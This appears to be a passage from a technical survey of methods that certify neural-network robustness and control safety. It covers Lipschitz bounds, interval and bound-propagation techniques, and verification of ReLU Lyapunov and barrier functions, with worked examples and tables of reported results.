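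If the second neuron has slope s, the gradient is (1 − s, 1 + s), and its entries add up to 2 for every s between 0 and 1. The first entry reaches its maximum of 1 only when s = 0, and the second reaches its maximum of 2 only when s = 1. Adding the two maxima gives 3 instead of 2 because it treats s as two independent slopes.

A different ε doesn't help here. Up to ε = 0.25, both neurons are on and the bound is 2, but the certified radius can't exceed ε. Beyond 0.25, the bound is 3. FastLin does better when applied directly to the output. Once the second neuron is undecided, its lower bound on f is 1.25 − 3ε. This stays positive up to ε = 5/12 (about 0.42).

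If we measure the perturbation in the 1-norm, the relevant size of the gradient is its largest entry. In the example this is 2, and the intervals also give 2. We no longer add the entries, so it doesn't matter that their maxima occur at different values of s. Weng and colleagues' results for two-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the MNIST digits, fit this explanation. For the 1-norm, FastLip certified an average radius of 5.10 and FastLin 3.88. For the max norm, FastLin's average radius was larger, at 0.031 compared with 0.025 for FastLip.

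### What depth does to the intervals

The next table gives average max-norm radii over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen rival class. The attack column gives the size of a perturbation that changed the label to the rival class, so no certificate for that class can exceed it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

| Network | FastLip | FastLin | Product of layer norms | Attack | FastLip time |
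|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0026 | 0.129 | 0.2 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.00007 | 0.148 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.00001 | 0.130 | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | below 0.00001 | 0.024 | 78 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | below 0.00001 | 0.019 | 119 s |
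| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | below 0.00001 | 0.022 | 29 s |

When the network grows from two layers to four, FastLip's radius on MNIST shrinks by a factor of more than nine, while the perturbation the attacks need stays about the same. With seven layers, the attack's perturbation is over 250 times FastLip's radius. Weng and colleagues attribute this gap to the last few layers, where many neurons are undecided. The recursion widens the gap because every neuron in the next layer uses the undecided slopes of the layer before, and the bound allows those slopes to take different values for each neuron.

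On networks with only 20 neurons per layer, the solver Reluplex could compute the exact smallest perturbation for comparison with the certified radii. FastLip certified a radius of 0.027 with two layers, where the exact value was 0.078, and 0.014 with three layers, where it was 0.068. For the three-layer network, Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image and FastLip took about 5 milliseconds. Some of the gap would remain even with the exact Lipschitz constant, because a score need not fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

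Training affected the radius more than the choice of method did. Adversarial training raised FastLip's radius on the three-layer MNIST network from 0.012 to 0.116 and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.3%.

### Carrying linear functions backwards

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, preserve some of the connections between entries by propagating linear functions instead of pairs of numbers. They work in the max norm and treat one output at a time. Let J_k be the row of that output's derivatives with respect to the values entering layer k. Then J₁ is the gradient, J_n is the output's row of weights in the last layer, and

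J_k = J_{k+1} D_k W_k

The method first computes the neuron ranges and an interval [L, U] for each entry of every J_k. It then bounds the norm of J₁ as follows.

1. Replace the absolute value of each gradient entry by the straight line that agrees with it at L and U. The absolute value is convex, so the line lies on or above it between those points. The norm is now at most a linear function of J₁.
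2. Substitute J₂D₁W₁ for J₁. The function now contains products sJ, where J is an entry of J₂ and s is a neuron's slope.
3. Where s is unknown, replace the product by a linear bound that contains only J.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the following layers until only the known weights of the last layer remain.

Step 3 distinguishes three cases for an undecided slope:

| Range of J | Lower bound on sJ | Upper bound on sJ |
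|---|---|---|
| L ≥ 0 | 0 | J |
| U ≤ 0 | J | 0 |
| L < 0 < U | −L(J − U)/(U − L) | U(J − L)/(U − L) |

The method uses the upper bound if the product has a positive coefficient and the lower bound otherwise. In the last row, the upper line rises from 0 at J = L to U at J = U, and the lower line rises from L to 0. Shi and colleagues prove that any other valid line is looser everywhere strictly between L and U.

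RecurJac, a 2019 refinement of FastLip, uses the constants L and U in this last case. Shi and colleagues show that their method becomes RecurJac if it uses the same constants there. The region between RecurJac's constants has area (U − L)², and the region between the two sloping lines has half that area.

In the example at (1, 0.5), both gradient entries are non-negative, so step 1 replaces the norm by their sum. Substituting the weights gives

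(s₁ − s₂) + (s₁ + s₂) = 2s₁

The undecided slope s₂ cancels before the bound is computed. The first neuron is on, so s₁ = 1 and the bound is 2, which restores the certified radius of 0.5.

Cancellation isn't always complete. On the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, both neurons are undecided and the first gradient entry, s₁ − s₂, may have either sign. The line that bounds its absolute value from above is then the constant 1, so the bound is 1 + s₁ + s₂ ≤ 3, the same as from intervals.

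Branch and bound can remove this loss. If we split the square according to the first neuron, the gradient is (−s₂, s₂) where that neuron is off and (1 − s₂, 1 + s₂) where it is on. The signs of both entries are now known, and the bound is 2 on each part. LipBaB, which works with intervals, needed a second split to reach this bound.

Shi and colleagues repeatedly split the parts with the loosest bounds. They choose which neuron to split by multiplying the area between its two lines by its coefficient in the linear function, which estimates how much the split would help. Their split leaves out inputs to the neuron within about a billionth of zero. A strict proof should split at zero, which is safe because a neuron that never has a positive input can be replaced with zero.

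### Bounds and running times

Shi and colleagues could compare their bounds with exact values on small networks trained on synthetic data with 16 inputs. The networks below have 32 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Method | Bound, depth 4 | Time | Bound, depth 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 37.0 | under 0.01 s | 181 | under 0.01 s |
| LipSDP | 24.6 | 29 s | 49.0 | 1,827 s |
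| LipMIP | 12.32 (exact) | 382 s | 18,938 (stopped early) | 1,000 s |
| LipBaB | 13.7 | 60 s | 964 | 61 s |
| RecurJac | 14.0 | 24 s | 195 | 42 s |
| Shi and colleagues, no splitting | 13.2 | 9 s | 35.6 | 22 s |
| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 12.36 | 16 s | 30.3 | 60 s |

At depth 4, splitting came within 0.4% of the exact value in about a twenty-fourth of LipMIP's time. At depth 8, RecurJac's local bound was worse than the plain product of layer norms, which ignores the region altogether. (The LipSDP figures include a factor of 4 for converting from the Euclidean norm, so they understate that method.)

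The optimality theorem doesn't guarantee a better final result in every experiment. At depth 2, RecurJac gave 15.45, while Shi and colleagues' method gave 16.00 without splitting and the exact value, 15.42, with splitting. The two methods are comparable in theory only if they start from the same neuron ranges, and the programs probably computed different ranges.

Local bounds also lose their advantage as the region grows. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, the new method gave a bound of 17.5 at radius 0.1 and 40.3 at radius 0.2, which splitting reduced to 32.7. LipSDP, whose bound holds for all inputs, gave 27.3 at both radii.

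No exact values are available for larger networks. The next table shows averages over 100 test images, without splitting. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
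| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Each convolutional network also has two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues ran RecurJac's rule in their own program, because the original couldn't handle networks that large. Splitting for up to a minute lowered the bound for the smallest MNIST network from 688 to 397, but lowered it for the convolutional one only from 5,473 to 5,459.

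The largest of these networks, which has four convolutional layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, has about 94,000 ReLU neurons, judging by its layer sizes. Its bound L is still far too large to certify anything useful. The bound applies to the whole score vector, so a margin m gives a radius of m/(2L). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000005, while the smallest possible change to a stored pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. Shi and colleagues say that deeper networks, such as those with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet, are out of reach, and they expect looser results in the Euclidean norm.

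The intervals for single entries can be useful even when the norm bound is not. If the interval for one derivative over a region lies above zero, the output rises with that input throughout the region. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. They let one feature vary over its whole range and fixed the others. Their method proved that the prediction rises with years of education for 58 of 100 people, against 55 for RecurJac, and with age for 40, against 32. Jin and Lavaei's stability theorem also requires intervals of this kind for a controller.

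### Local bounds in training and in semidefinite programs

When an ordinary network has a local Lipschitz constant in the thousands, a tighter enclosure can't make the certificate useful. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore make the local bound part of training. They start from the product of layer norms, which is fast enough to recompute at every training step. Before computing the norms, they delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices for neurons whose output is constant near the training example.

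In the example network near (0, 1), where the second neuron is off, the deletion leaves the row (1, 1) in the first layer and the single weight 1 in the second. The Euclidean product falls from 2 to √2, the local constant that certifies the full distance to the boundary. Around (1, 0.5), with coordinate changes up to 0.5, neither neuron's output is constant, so the product stays at 2. An undecided neuron contributes as much to this bound as one that is always on.

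*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses local information in semidefinite programs. LipSDP gives every ReLU the slope range [0, 1], because it covers all inputs. If the input region limits a neuron's input to a range [l, u], its slopes may occupy a smaller interval [α, β], and the constraint on changes becomes

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

Clarke's mean value theorem justifies this step because the constraint concerns average slopes. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the region has a single slope, while one that may switch keeps the full slope interval [0, 1]. The gain therefore again depends on how many neurons are known not to switch within the region.

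Local slope ranges add to what LipSDP already gains from treating the layers together. For |x| near zero, both neurons are undecided, so the deletion step doesn't help, but LipSDP's bound is still exact.

### Fog, contrast and rotation

So far the perturbation has been an arbitrary change to each pixel. Fog or a camera tilt also changes thousands of pixels at once, but the change depends on only one or two numbers. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the generalised Jacobian with respect to those numbers. Its tool, DeepJ, analyses the perturbation and the network together.

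DeepJ builds on dual numbers, which have the form a + bε with ε² = 0. (This ε is a symbol, not a radius.) The first part is a value and the second its derivative. Multiplication reproduces the product rule:

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε

A dual number pairs a value with its derivative, so running a program on dual numbers computes derivatives from input to output. This forward order suits the problem because it needs about one pass for each input of interest, and here there are only one or two. DeepJ replaces both parts with intervals, the first containing all values over the region and the second all generalised derivatives.

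Laurel and colleagues illustrate this with a contrast change of strength α, which turns a pixel x into

x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α)/(1 − α)))

Take x = 0.95 and let α range from 0 to 0.1. The derivative of α with respect to itself is 1, so α starts as [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε.

1. The numerator becomes [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε and the denominator [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε.
2. The quotient rule gives [0.9, 1.05] + [0.4, 0.62]ε.
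3. The value may lie on either side of 1, so the minimum with 1 may have the quotient's slope or slope 0. The result is [0.9, 1] + [0, 0.62]ε.
4. The maximum with 0 changes nothing, because the value is positive.

Step 3 treats the kink as Clarke's definition does.

The example also repeats the error of treating one unknown as two. The value 1.05 combines the numerator at α = 0 with the denominator at α = 0.1. The quotient reaches 1 only at α = 0.1, so for smaller α the pixel does not reach the limit, and its slope lies between 0.45 and 0.56.

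Laurel and colleagues pass this pixel and a second one, with value 0.2, through a network with two hidden neurons and two outputs. The derivative intervals at the outputs are [−0.01, 0.19] and [−0.84, 0.012]. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 can therefore change the second output by at most 0.084. That output's true slope is about −0.38 at α = 0 and −0.43 just below 0.1, so the bound is roughly twice as large as it needs to be.

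Their soundness theorem guarantees that the second part of the result contains the whole generalised Jacobian over the region. If the intervals entering an operation contain all values and generalised derivatives, Clarke's rules for sums, products and compositions ensure that the intervals leaving it do too, so the guarantee carries through the program one operation at a time. The theorem requires functions that are locally Lipschitz and piecewise differentiable. A program with branches needs extra conditions, because a function that jumps between two branches has no Lipschitz constant.

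DeepJ also analyses haze and rotation, and combinations of the three changes. Laurel and colleagues report that its bounds are up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from multiplying the network's global Lipschitz constant by the perturbation's local Lipschitz constant. Their largest network, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, has more than 62,000 neurons. On a CPU, the median time per image was at most 15 seconds for haze or contrast and under 1.4 minutes for rotation.

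If the derivative interval excludes zero, the output has no stationary point in the region. DeepJ can use this to study how the output varies with the perturbation. In the small example, both output intervals narrowly include zero although the true slopes are nonzero, so the test fails to rule out a stationary point.

### Does the bound converge, and does the computer get it right?

A sound bound may stay too large however long the program runs. Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger property, completeness, for an algorithm that estimates Lipschitz constants. For differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position, the algorithm can approximate the true constant as closely as the user asks. They describe completeness using domain theory, where a set of possible values represents partial information and a smaller set represents more. An algorithm is complete if its successive sets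 converge to the exact answer.

General position matters because dividing the region doesn't separate kinks that coincide. For the identity function written as 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), the slope bound stays at 2 on every interval around zero, however short.

Whether the bound converges also depends on the type of set used. Suppose we cover the square in the example with ever smaller boxes and store one interval per gradient entry. Some box always contains a point of the kink x₁ = x₂ > 0 away from the origin. Once the boxes are small enough, the first neuron is on in that box and the second is undecided, so the intervals are [0, 1] and [1, 2]. The max-norm bound is therefore 3, and shrinking the boxes further never lowers it to 2. Convergence requires sets that record which slopes occur together, such as the convex polytopes that Zhou and colleagues include in their framework alongside boxes.

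A complete method can still be slow. Zhou and colleagues class their own method as validated but not scalable, and see it as a source of reliable values for checking faster methods.

Zhou and colleagues also use "validated" to mean that rounding can't invalidate the result. Even when a proof is correct, the program may round an upper bound down. They therefore compute with intervals of arbitrary precision, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. They criticise Jordan and Dimakis for implementing a sound theory in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

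They present scalable and validated methods as two separate groups, but DeepJ nearly belongs to both because it has an optional mode that accounts for every rounding error. According to Laurel and colleagues, this mode takes 2.8 to 4.1 times as long and changes the computed constants negligibly.

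## 2023 to 2026: stability and safety functions that are themselves ReLU networks

So far the networks have been classifiers and controllers, and the functions used in the proofs have been simple. Jin and Lavaei, for example, prove stability with a quadratic storage function, whose level sets are ellipsoids. Ellipsoids often fit the set of states from which a system is safe poorly, so researchers also train ReLU networks to serve as the function in the proof. The proof requires the rate at which the network's output changes as the system moves, and the usual formula for that rate is undefined at a kink.

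### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Let the state x of a system follow dx/dt = v(x). A Lyapunov function V proves stability if it is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory that has not reached the equilibrium. A barrier function h proves safety if the set where h ≥ 0, called the safe set, contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, and no trajectory leaves it.

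For smooth functions, the chain rule gives the rates of change ∇V(x)·v(x) and ∇h(x)·v(x). The usual conditions are

∇V(x)·v(x) < 0 away from the equilibrium, and ∇h(x)·v(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but at the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

The function |x₁| + |x₂| is a ReLU network with four neurons and a natural candidate for V. It has no gradient on either axis, and a trajectory can run along an axis to the origin. The smooth condition is undefined at every point of such a trajectory.

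Clarke's generalised gradient gives conditions that make sense everywhere:

max { g·v(x) : g ∈ ∂V(x) } < 0 and min { g·v(x) : g ∈ ∂h(x) } ≥ −α(h(x))

In both cases, the condition must hold for every slope g in the set. This is enough because V(x(t)) is a locally Lipschitz function of time along a trajectory, so it is the integral of its rate of change. Wherever that rate exists, it is the derivative of V in the direction v(x), which is at most V°(x; v(x)), the largest value of g·v(x). The condition makes this value negative, so V falls. The same argument for −h shows that h changes at a rate of at least −α(h). This bound is positive when h is negative, so h would be rising there and could not have fallen from zero.

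For a fixed, continuous velocity, testing every slope at a kink often adds nothing to the ordinary barrier condition. If that condition holds at all differentiable points of an open region, it also holds for every slope at a kink there, because the continuity of v, h and α preserves the inequality under limits and averages. Kinks cause problems when the velocity jumps, when the condition is checked only on the boundary of the safe set, or when the control has not yet been chosen.

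### Max and min

Take two candidate barriers, each with a single ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + σ(x₂ − x₁) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − σ(x₁ − x₂)

At the origin, both have the generalised gradient {(1 − s, s) : 0 ≤ s ≤ 1}. If the velocity there is (1, −1), then g·v = 1 − 2s, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | all states except those with both coordinates negative | states with no negative coordinate |
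| True rate of change at the origin | 1 | −1 |
| Smallest g·v | −1 | −1 |
| Clarke condition at the origin | fails | fails |
| State a short time t later | (t, −t), inside the safe set | (t, −t), outside the safe set |

For the minimum, the condition loses nothing. The true rate in any direction v is min(v₁, v₂), which is also the smallest value of g·v. This happens whenever −h is regular in Clarke's sense, and so for every concave h. For the maximum, the condition fails although h rises at rate 1. (For Lyapunov functions it is the other way round, because their condition uses the largest value of g·v. It is exact for a maximum and can be too strict for a minimum.)

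The velocity at neighbouring states determines whether the condition has rejected a valid barrier. If the velocity is (1, −1) everywhere, the rejection is correct, because a state starting at the boundary point (−0.1, 0) immediately moves to where both coordinates are negative. The slope (0, 1) that fails at the origin is the gradient along this part of the boundary.

Now suppose the velocity switches from (1, 1) where x₁ < 0 to (1, −1) where x₁ ≥ 0. From (−0.1, 0) the state moves up and to the right, and x₁ keeps growing after it reaches zero. No trajectory leaves the safe set, so max(x₁, x₂) is a valid barrier, but it still fails the Clarke condition at the origin.

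The condition can also be too strict with a constant velocity. Consider

h(x) = x₂ + σ(x₂ − |x₁|)

with velocity (1, 0). The safe set is the half-plane x₂ ≥ 0, and the state moves parallel to its edge, so it never leaves. But above the origin, where x₂ > |x₁|, the gradients are (1, 2) on the left and (−1, 2) on the right. The vector (−1, 2) belongs to the generalised gradient at the origin and gives g·v = −1. The two pieces with these gradients touch the edge of the safe set only at the origin, so their slopes have no bearing on whether a trajectory can cross it. An exact condition has to leave them out.

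### A corner where no control works

A control barrier function is a barrier for a system whose control u is still to be chosen. At every point on the boundary, some permitted control must keep the state in the safe set. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which only the kinks reveal that this is impossible:

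dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂, b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|

The safe set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin, and u can be any real number. On each side of the diamond, the gradient of b has first entry 1 or −1. A large enough control of the right sign therefore makes b rise, so every point where b is differentiable passes the test.

At the top corner (0, 1), however, x₂ grows at rate 5 whatever u is, so the state leaves the diamond there and this single point makes the system unsafe. Safety requires u to be at most about −5 just to the right of the corner and at least about 5 just to the left. The Clarke condition fails at the corner because the slopes (−1, −1) and (1, −1) give rates −u − 5 and u − 5, and no u makes both non-negative.

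Zhang and colleagues replace the requirement on all slopes with an exact condition. At a boundary point where several of the network's linear regions meet, it is enough that, for some control, the velocity doesn't point out of at least one region and b, calculated with that region's slope, doesn't decrease along the velocity. For max(x₁, x₂) at the origin with velocity (1, −1), the region x₁ ≥ x₂ meets both conditions because the state moves into it and the function rises there at rate 1.

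The velocities that this condition allows form a union of cones, one per region. This union is the Bouligand tangent cone, which consists of the directions in which one can approach the point from within the set. Zhang and colleagues identify it with Clarke's tangent cone, but Clarke's cone is always convex and the union need not be. For max(x₁, x₂) at the origin, the union contains every velocity with v₁ ≥ 0 or v₂ ≥ 0, while Clarke's cone contains only those that satisfy both inequalities.

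### Checking the boundary piece by piece

Their algorithm needs to examine only the regions that the boundary b = 0 passes through:

1. Divide the state space into small boxes, bound b on each, and keep the boxes that may contain a boundary point.
2. In each remaining box, use interval bounds to find the undecided neurons, and list the on/off patterns they allow.
3. Use linear programs to discard patterns that no boundary point has, and to find out which of the remaining regions meet on the boundary.
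4. For each region and each intersection of regions, search for a state at which no permitted control works.

The search in step 4 is in general a nonlinear optimisation problem, but special cases are easy. If the control is unlimited and always acts in the same directions, a region passes if at least one of those directions is not perpendicular to its gradient.

The algorithm checks only whether a safe control exists, so it can accept a barrier that a particular controller would violate. In an obstacle-avoidance problem for a drone, the solver dReal, which decides logical formulas about real numbers, rejected a barrier with 32 neurons. At the state dReal returned, the intended controller made b fall at a rate of 1.30, while with no control b would have risen at a rate of 0.0095. Zhang and colleagues accept the barrier and correct the controller while the system runs, replacing the intended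 control at each moment with the closest permitted one.

For a system with a two-dimensional state, the check took 0.4 seconds with 20 neurons and 108 seconds with 1,024. dReal and another solver, Z3, ran for over three hours without an answer once the network had 64 neurons. More state dimensions made the problem much harder. For the drone, which has a three-dimensional state, a barrier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 3.3 hours. Nearly all of that time was spent listing the boundary regions, and only 18 seconds checking them. For a spacecraft with a six-dimensional state, a barrier with three layers of 32 neurons had 207,405 boundary regions and took 3.9 hours.

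### Training a network that is easier to check

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of regions by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows when nearby states on the boundary have different on/off patterns. A pattern consists of zeros and ones and has no useful derivative, so the penalty uses a smooth approximation. For a spacecraft barrier with four layers of 8 neurons, the strongest penalty cut the boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set still covered the same share of the safe region. But in one of the drone cases, the penalty cut the regions from 40 to 13 and reduced the coverage by about 6%.

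SEEV also lists the regions differently, which avoids covering the whole state space with boxes. It starts from one region on the boundary, switches one neuron at a time, and uses a linear program to keep only the neighbouring regions that touch the boundary. It then tries faster tests before exact ones. For example, if b rises without any control at an intersection of regions, u = 0 is safe there and no further search is needed.

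| System | Dimensions | Hidden layers | SEEV | Method of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (a standard test system) | 2 | 2 of 512 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Drone | 3 | 4 of 16 | 0.65 s | 36.7 s |
| Drone | 3 | 1 of 128 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 of 8 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| Eight-dimensional test system | 8 | 4 of 16 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

Checking intersections took measurable time only for the spacecraft, where it accounted for 14.3 of the 60.1 seconds. For the other systems, the fast tests were enough. The networks remain small, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-dimensional systems are still difficult.

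### A condition that can also refute

If the controller is already fixed, the intersections don't need a separate check. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, start from a theorem in a textbook that Clarke co-wrote. For a closed set and a locally Lipschitz velocity, three statements are equivalent:

- No trajectory leaves the set.
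- At every boundary point, the velocity lies in the Bouligand cone.
- At every boundary point, the velocity lies in Clarke's cone.

The cones can differ at a single point, as they do for max(x₁, x₂) at the origin. But if the velocity satisfies the weaker requirement at every boundary point, it also satisfies the stronger one. For example, the constant velocity (1, −1) lies in the Bouligand cone at the origin but not at (−0.1, 0), where it fails both requirements.

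Clarke's cone is easier to compute. Call a linear region a boundary region if the boundary cuts through it or covers one of its flat faces, so that the two share a piece with one dimension fewer than the state space. Ren and colleagues prove that the safe set is invariant if and only if

wᵢ·v(x) ≥ 0

for every boundary region i, with gradient wᵢ, and every boundary point x in it, including the points on the region's edge. For h(x) = x₂ + σ(x₂ − |x₁|), the pieces above the origin share only one point with the boundary, so they don't count. The gradient of the boundary regions is (0, 1), which gives 0 for the velocity (1, 0), and the barrier passes.

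The saving comes from places where many regions meet. If ten regions meet at one point, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations to consider, but at most ten gradients.

The theorem requires a locally Lipschitz velocity. With the switching velocity used earlier, max(x₁, x₂) fails the condition even though no trajectory leaves the safe set. A ReLU controller is locally Lipschitz, so it does not cause this problem.

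Ren and colleagues also assume that h is zero only on the boundary of the safe set. The earlier example, σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), violates this assumption because it is zero throughout the wedge x₁ < −|x₂|. Subtracting a small constant from the network's output would make it negative there and remove the problem.

They criticise earlier methods for treating ReLU's derivative as a step function, because the theorem behind those methods covers only smooth barriers. They are right that the proof doesn't apply, but some of the results still hold. If a method allows both slopes for every neuron that may switch, a barrier that passes with every choice of these slopes is valid for a locally Lipschitz velocity, provided h is zero only on the boundary.

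Since the new condition is necessary as well as sufficient, one boundary state with wᵢ·v(x) < 0 proves that the barrier is invalid. An ordinary optimiser can search for such a state, and it doesn't have to find the worst one. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal tries to prove that none exists. dReal allows a small numerical error, so a possible violation it reports doesn't settle whether the barrier is valid.

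Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained barriers, verifying 17 and refuting the other seven. Training had produced an invalid barrier in almost a third of the cases, which is a strong argument for checking. The table compares some of their running times with those of the 2023 method. They give no unit, but if the times are in seconds, the longest run took 8.6 hours.

| System | Dimensions | Hidden layers | Time | Result | Time, 2023 method | Result, 2023 method |
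|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 1 of 32 | 3.9 | verified | 24.1 | verified |
| Arch3 | 2 | 2 of 96 | 774 | refuted | 1,645 | unknown |
| Complex | 3 | 2 of 96 | 19,686 | verified | – | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 2 of 24 | 22,571 | refuted | – | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 2 of 8 | 348 | verified | 4,381 | unknown |
| Decay | 6 | 2 of 12 | 31,113 | refuted | – | out of memory |

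The 2023 method verified five of the seven barriers for Arch3 and none for the other systems. It was slightly faster in only one case, a single layer of 128 neurons, where it didn't reach a result. The comparison leaves out SEEV, which also improved on the 2023 method, and the problem for which Zhang and colleagues designed their condition, where the control is still free. Intersections have to be checked in that problem, because two neighbouring regions may each have a control that works for their own gradient but none that works for both, as at the top of the diamond.

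### Unions of invariant sets

Training a barrier function is a non-convex problem and may produce an invalid barrier. Samanipour and Poonawala (2026) compute the barrier by linear programming instead, in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*. They fit a small ReLU network to the system's velocity under a chosen controller. This network divides the state space into cells where the approximate velocity is linear. The barrier is also linear on each cell, with unknown coefficients. For α(h) = ch with fixed c, the barrier condition is linear in those coefficients, and it holds throughout a cell if it holds at the cell's corners.

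Different values of c give different safe sets. Earlier work kept the largest and discarded the rest. But if no trajectory leaves any of the sets, none leaves their union, and the union has the barrier

h(x) = max { h₁(x), …, h_m(x) }

The Clarke condition causes no loss here, although h is again a maximum, for which the condition can be too strict. Wherever several hᵢ tie for the maximum, each satisfies its own inequality at the same velocity. The generalised gradient of h lies in the convex hull of the generalised gradients of these hᵢ, so every slope in it satisfies the condition for h. Only α has to change, using the largest c where h is positive and the smallest where h is negative.

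Samanipour and Poonawala state the nonsmooth condition with the largest value of g·v instead of the smallest, so only one slope has to satisfy it. This does not affect the linear programs, which impose the inequality in every cell. It matters in the final step, which returns to the true system and tests whether a permitted control exists on each flat piece of the boundary. The test allows a different control on each piece, even at a kink where two pieces meet. With controls between −10 and 10, the diamond would pass because u = −5 works on the upper right side and u = 5 on the upper left, yet the state escapes through the corner between them. The published examples may well be valid, but to prove it, the test would have to require a single control that works for all the pieces meeting at such a kink.

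| System | Dimensions | Neurons in the velocity model | Computing the barrier | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 8 | 34 s | 12 s |
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | 20 | 57 s | 23 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 15 | 1,349 s | 117 s |

Samanipour and Poonawala compare their 20-neuron network with the network of two 256-neuron layers that Zhang and colleagues checked in about 315 seconds. The comparison is of little use for judging speed, because the smaller network models the system's velocity, while the larger one is the barrier function.

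### Smooth functions with ReLU controllers

Another way to deal with kinks is to use a Lyapunov function that has none. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a Lyapunov network V with activations that have three continuous derivatives. V has an ordinary gradient, so this part of the proof needs no generalised gradient. The controller is a separate network and may use ReLU. Its kinks don't make the rate of change of V undefined, because that rate depends on the controller's output but not its gradient.

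The system also has a disturbance d, which acts through a matrix G and has length at most ε(x). The disturbance can raise the rate of change of V by at most ‖GᵀV′‖ε(x), where V′ is the gradient of V. Wei and colleagues require the total rate, including this term, to stay below a negative bound at every state farther than μ from the equilibrium. Within μ, the disturbance may be stronger than the controller's correction. The certificate therefore proves only that trajectories never leave a certain level set of V, and that those starting close enough end up, and stay, within a fixed distance of the equilibrium, which they may not reach. With no disturbance and μ = 0, the certificate proves ordinary asymptotic stability.

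They verify the condition by branch and bound over the state space, which is easier when V is smooth. If the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of V has norm at most M, then replacing V by its tangent plane at the centre of a cell of radius r causes an error of at most Mr²/2. Halving r divides this bound by four, but only halves the bound Lr obtained from a Lipschitz constant L alone. A ReLU network has no such M because its gradient jumps at kinks.

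Both networks have layers with built-in limits on their Lipschitz constants. For V, these limits give explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives. For a ReLU controller, the Lipschitz limit bounds the norm of every generalised Jacobian, and therefore how much the control can vary within a cell. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of V doesn't exclude any Lyapunov function with a finite constant, because multiplying V by a small positive number doesn't change its sign or the sign of its rate of change. Wei and colleagues apply the method to six systems, including a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

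### An energy that supplies its own barrier

Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, avoid a separate search for a barrier by building one into the model of the system. Their network learns an energy H(z), and the model's state z follows

dz/dt = (J − R)∇H(z) + Gu

where u is an external input. The matrices J, R and G may depend on z. J is antisymmetric and leaves the energy unchanged, while R has no negative eigenvalue and can only remove energy. Around an isolated minimum z\* of H, the barrier is h(z) = ε − (H(z) − H(z\*)) for a chosen ε > 0. Its safe set is the part of the valley around z\* that lies no more than ε above the bottom.

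At a boundary point, the system loses energy at the rate ∇H·R∇H, and an input of size ‖u‖ can add at most ‖Gᵀ∇H‖\*‖u‖. The state therefore can't leave the valley while

‖u‖ ≤ (∇H·R∇H) / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖\*

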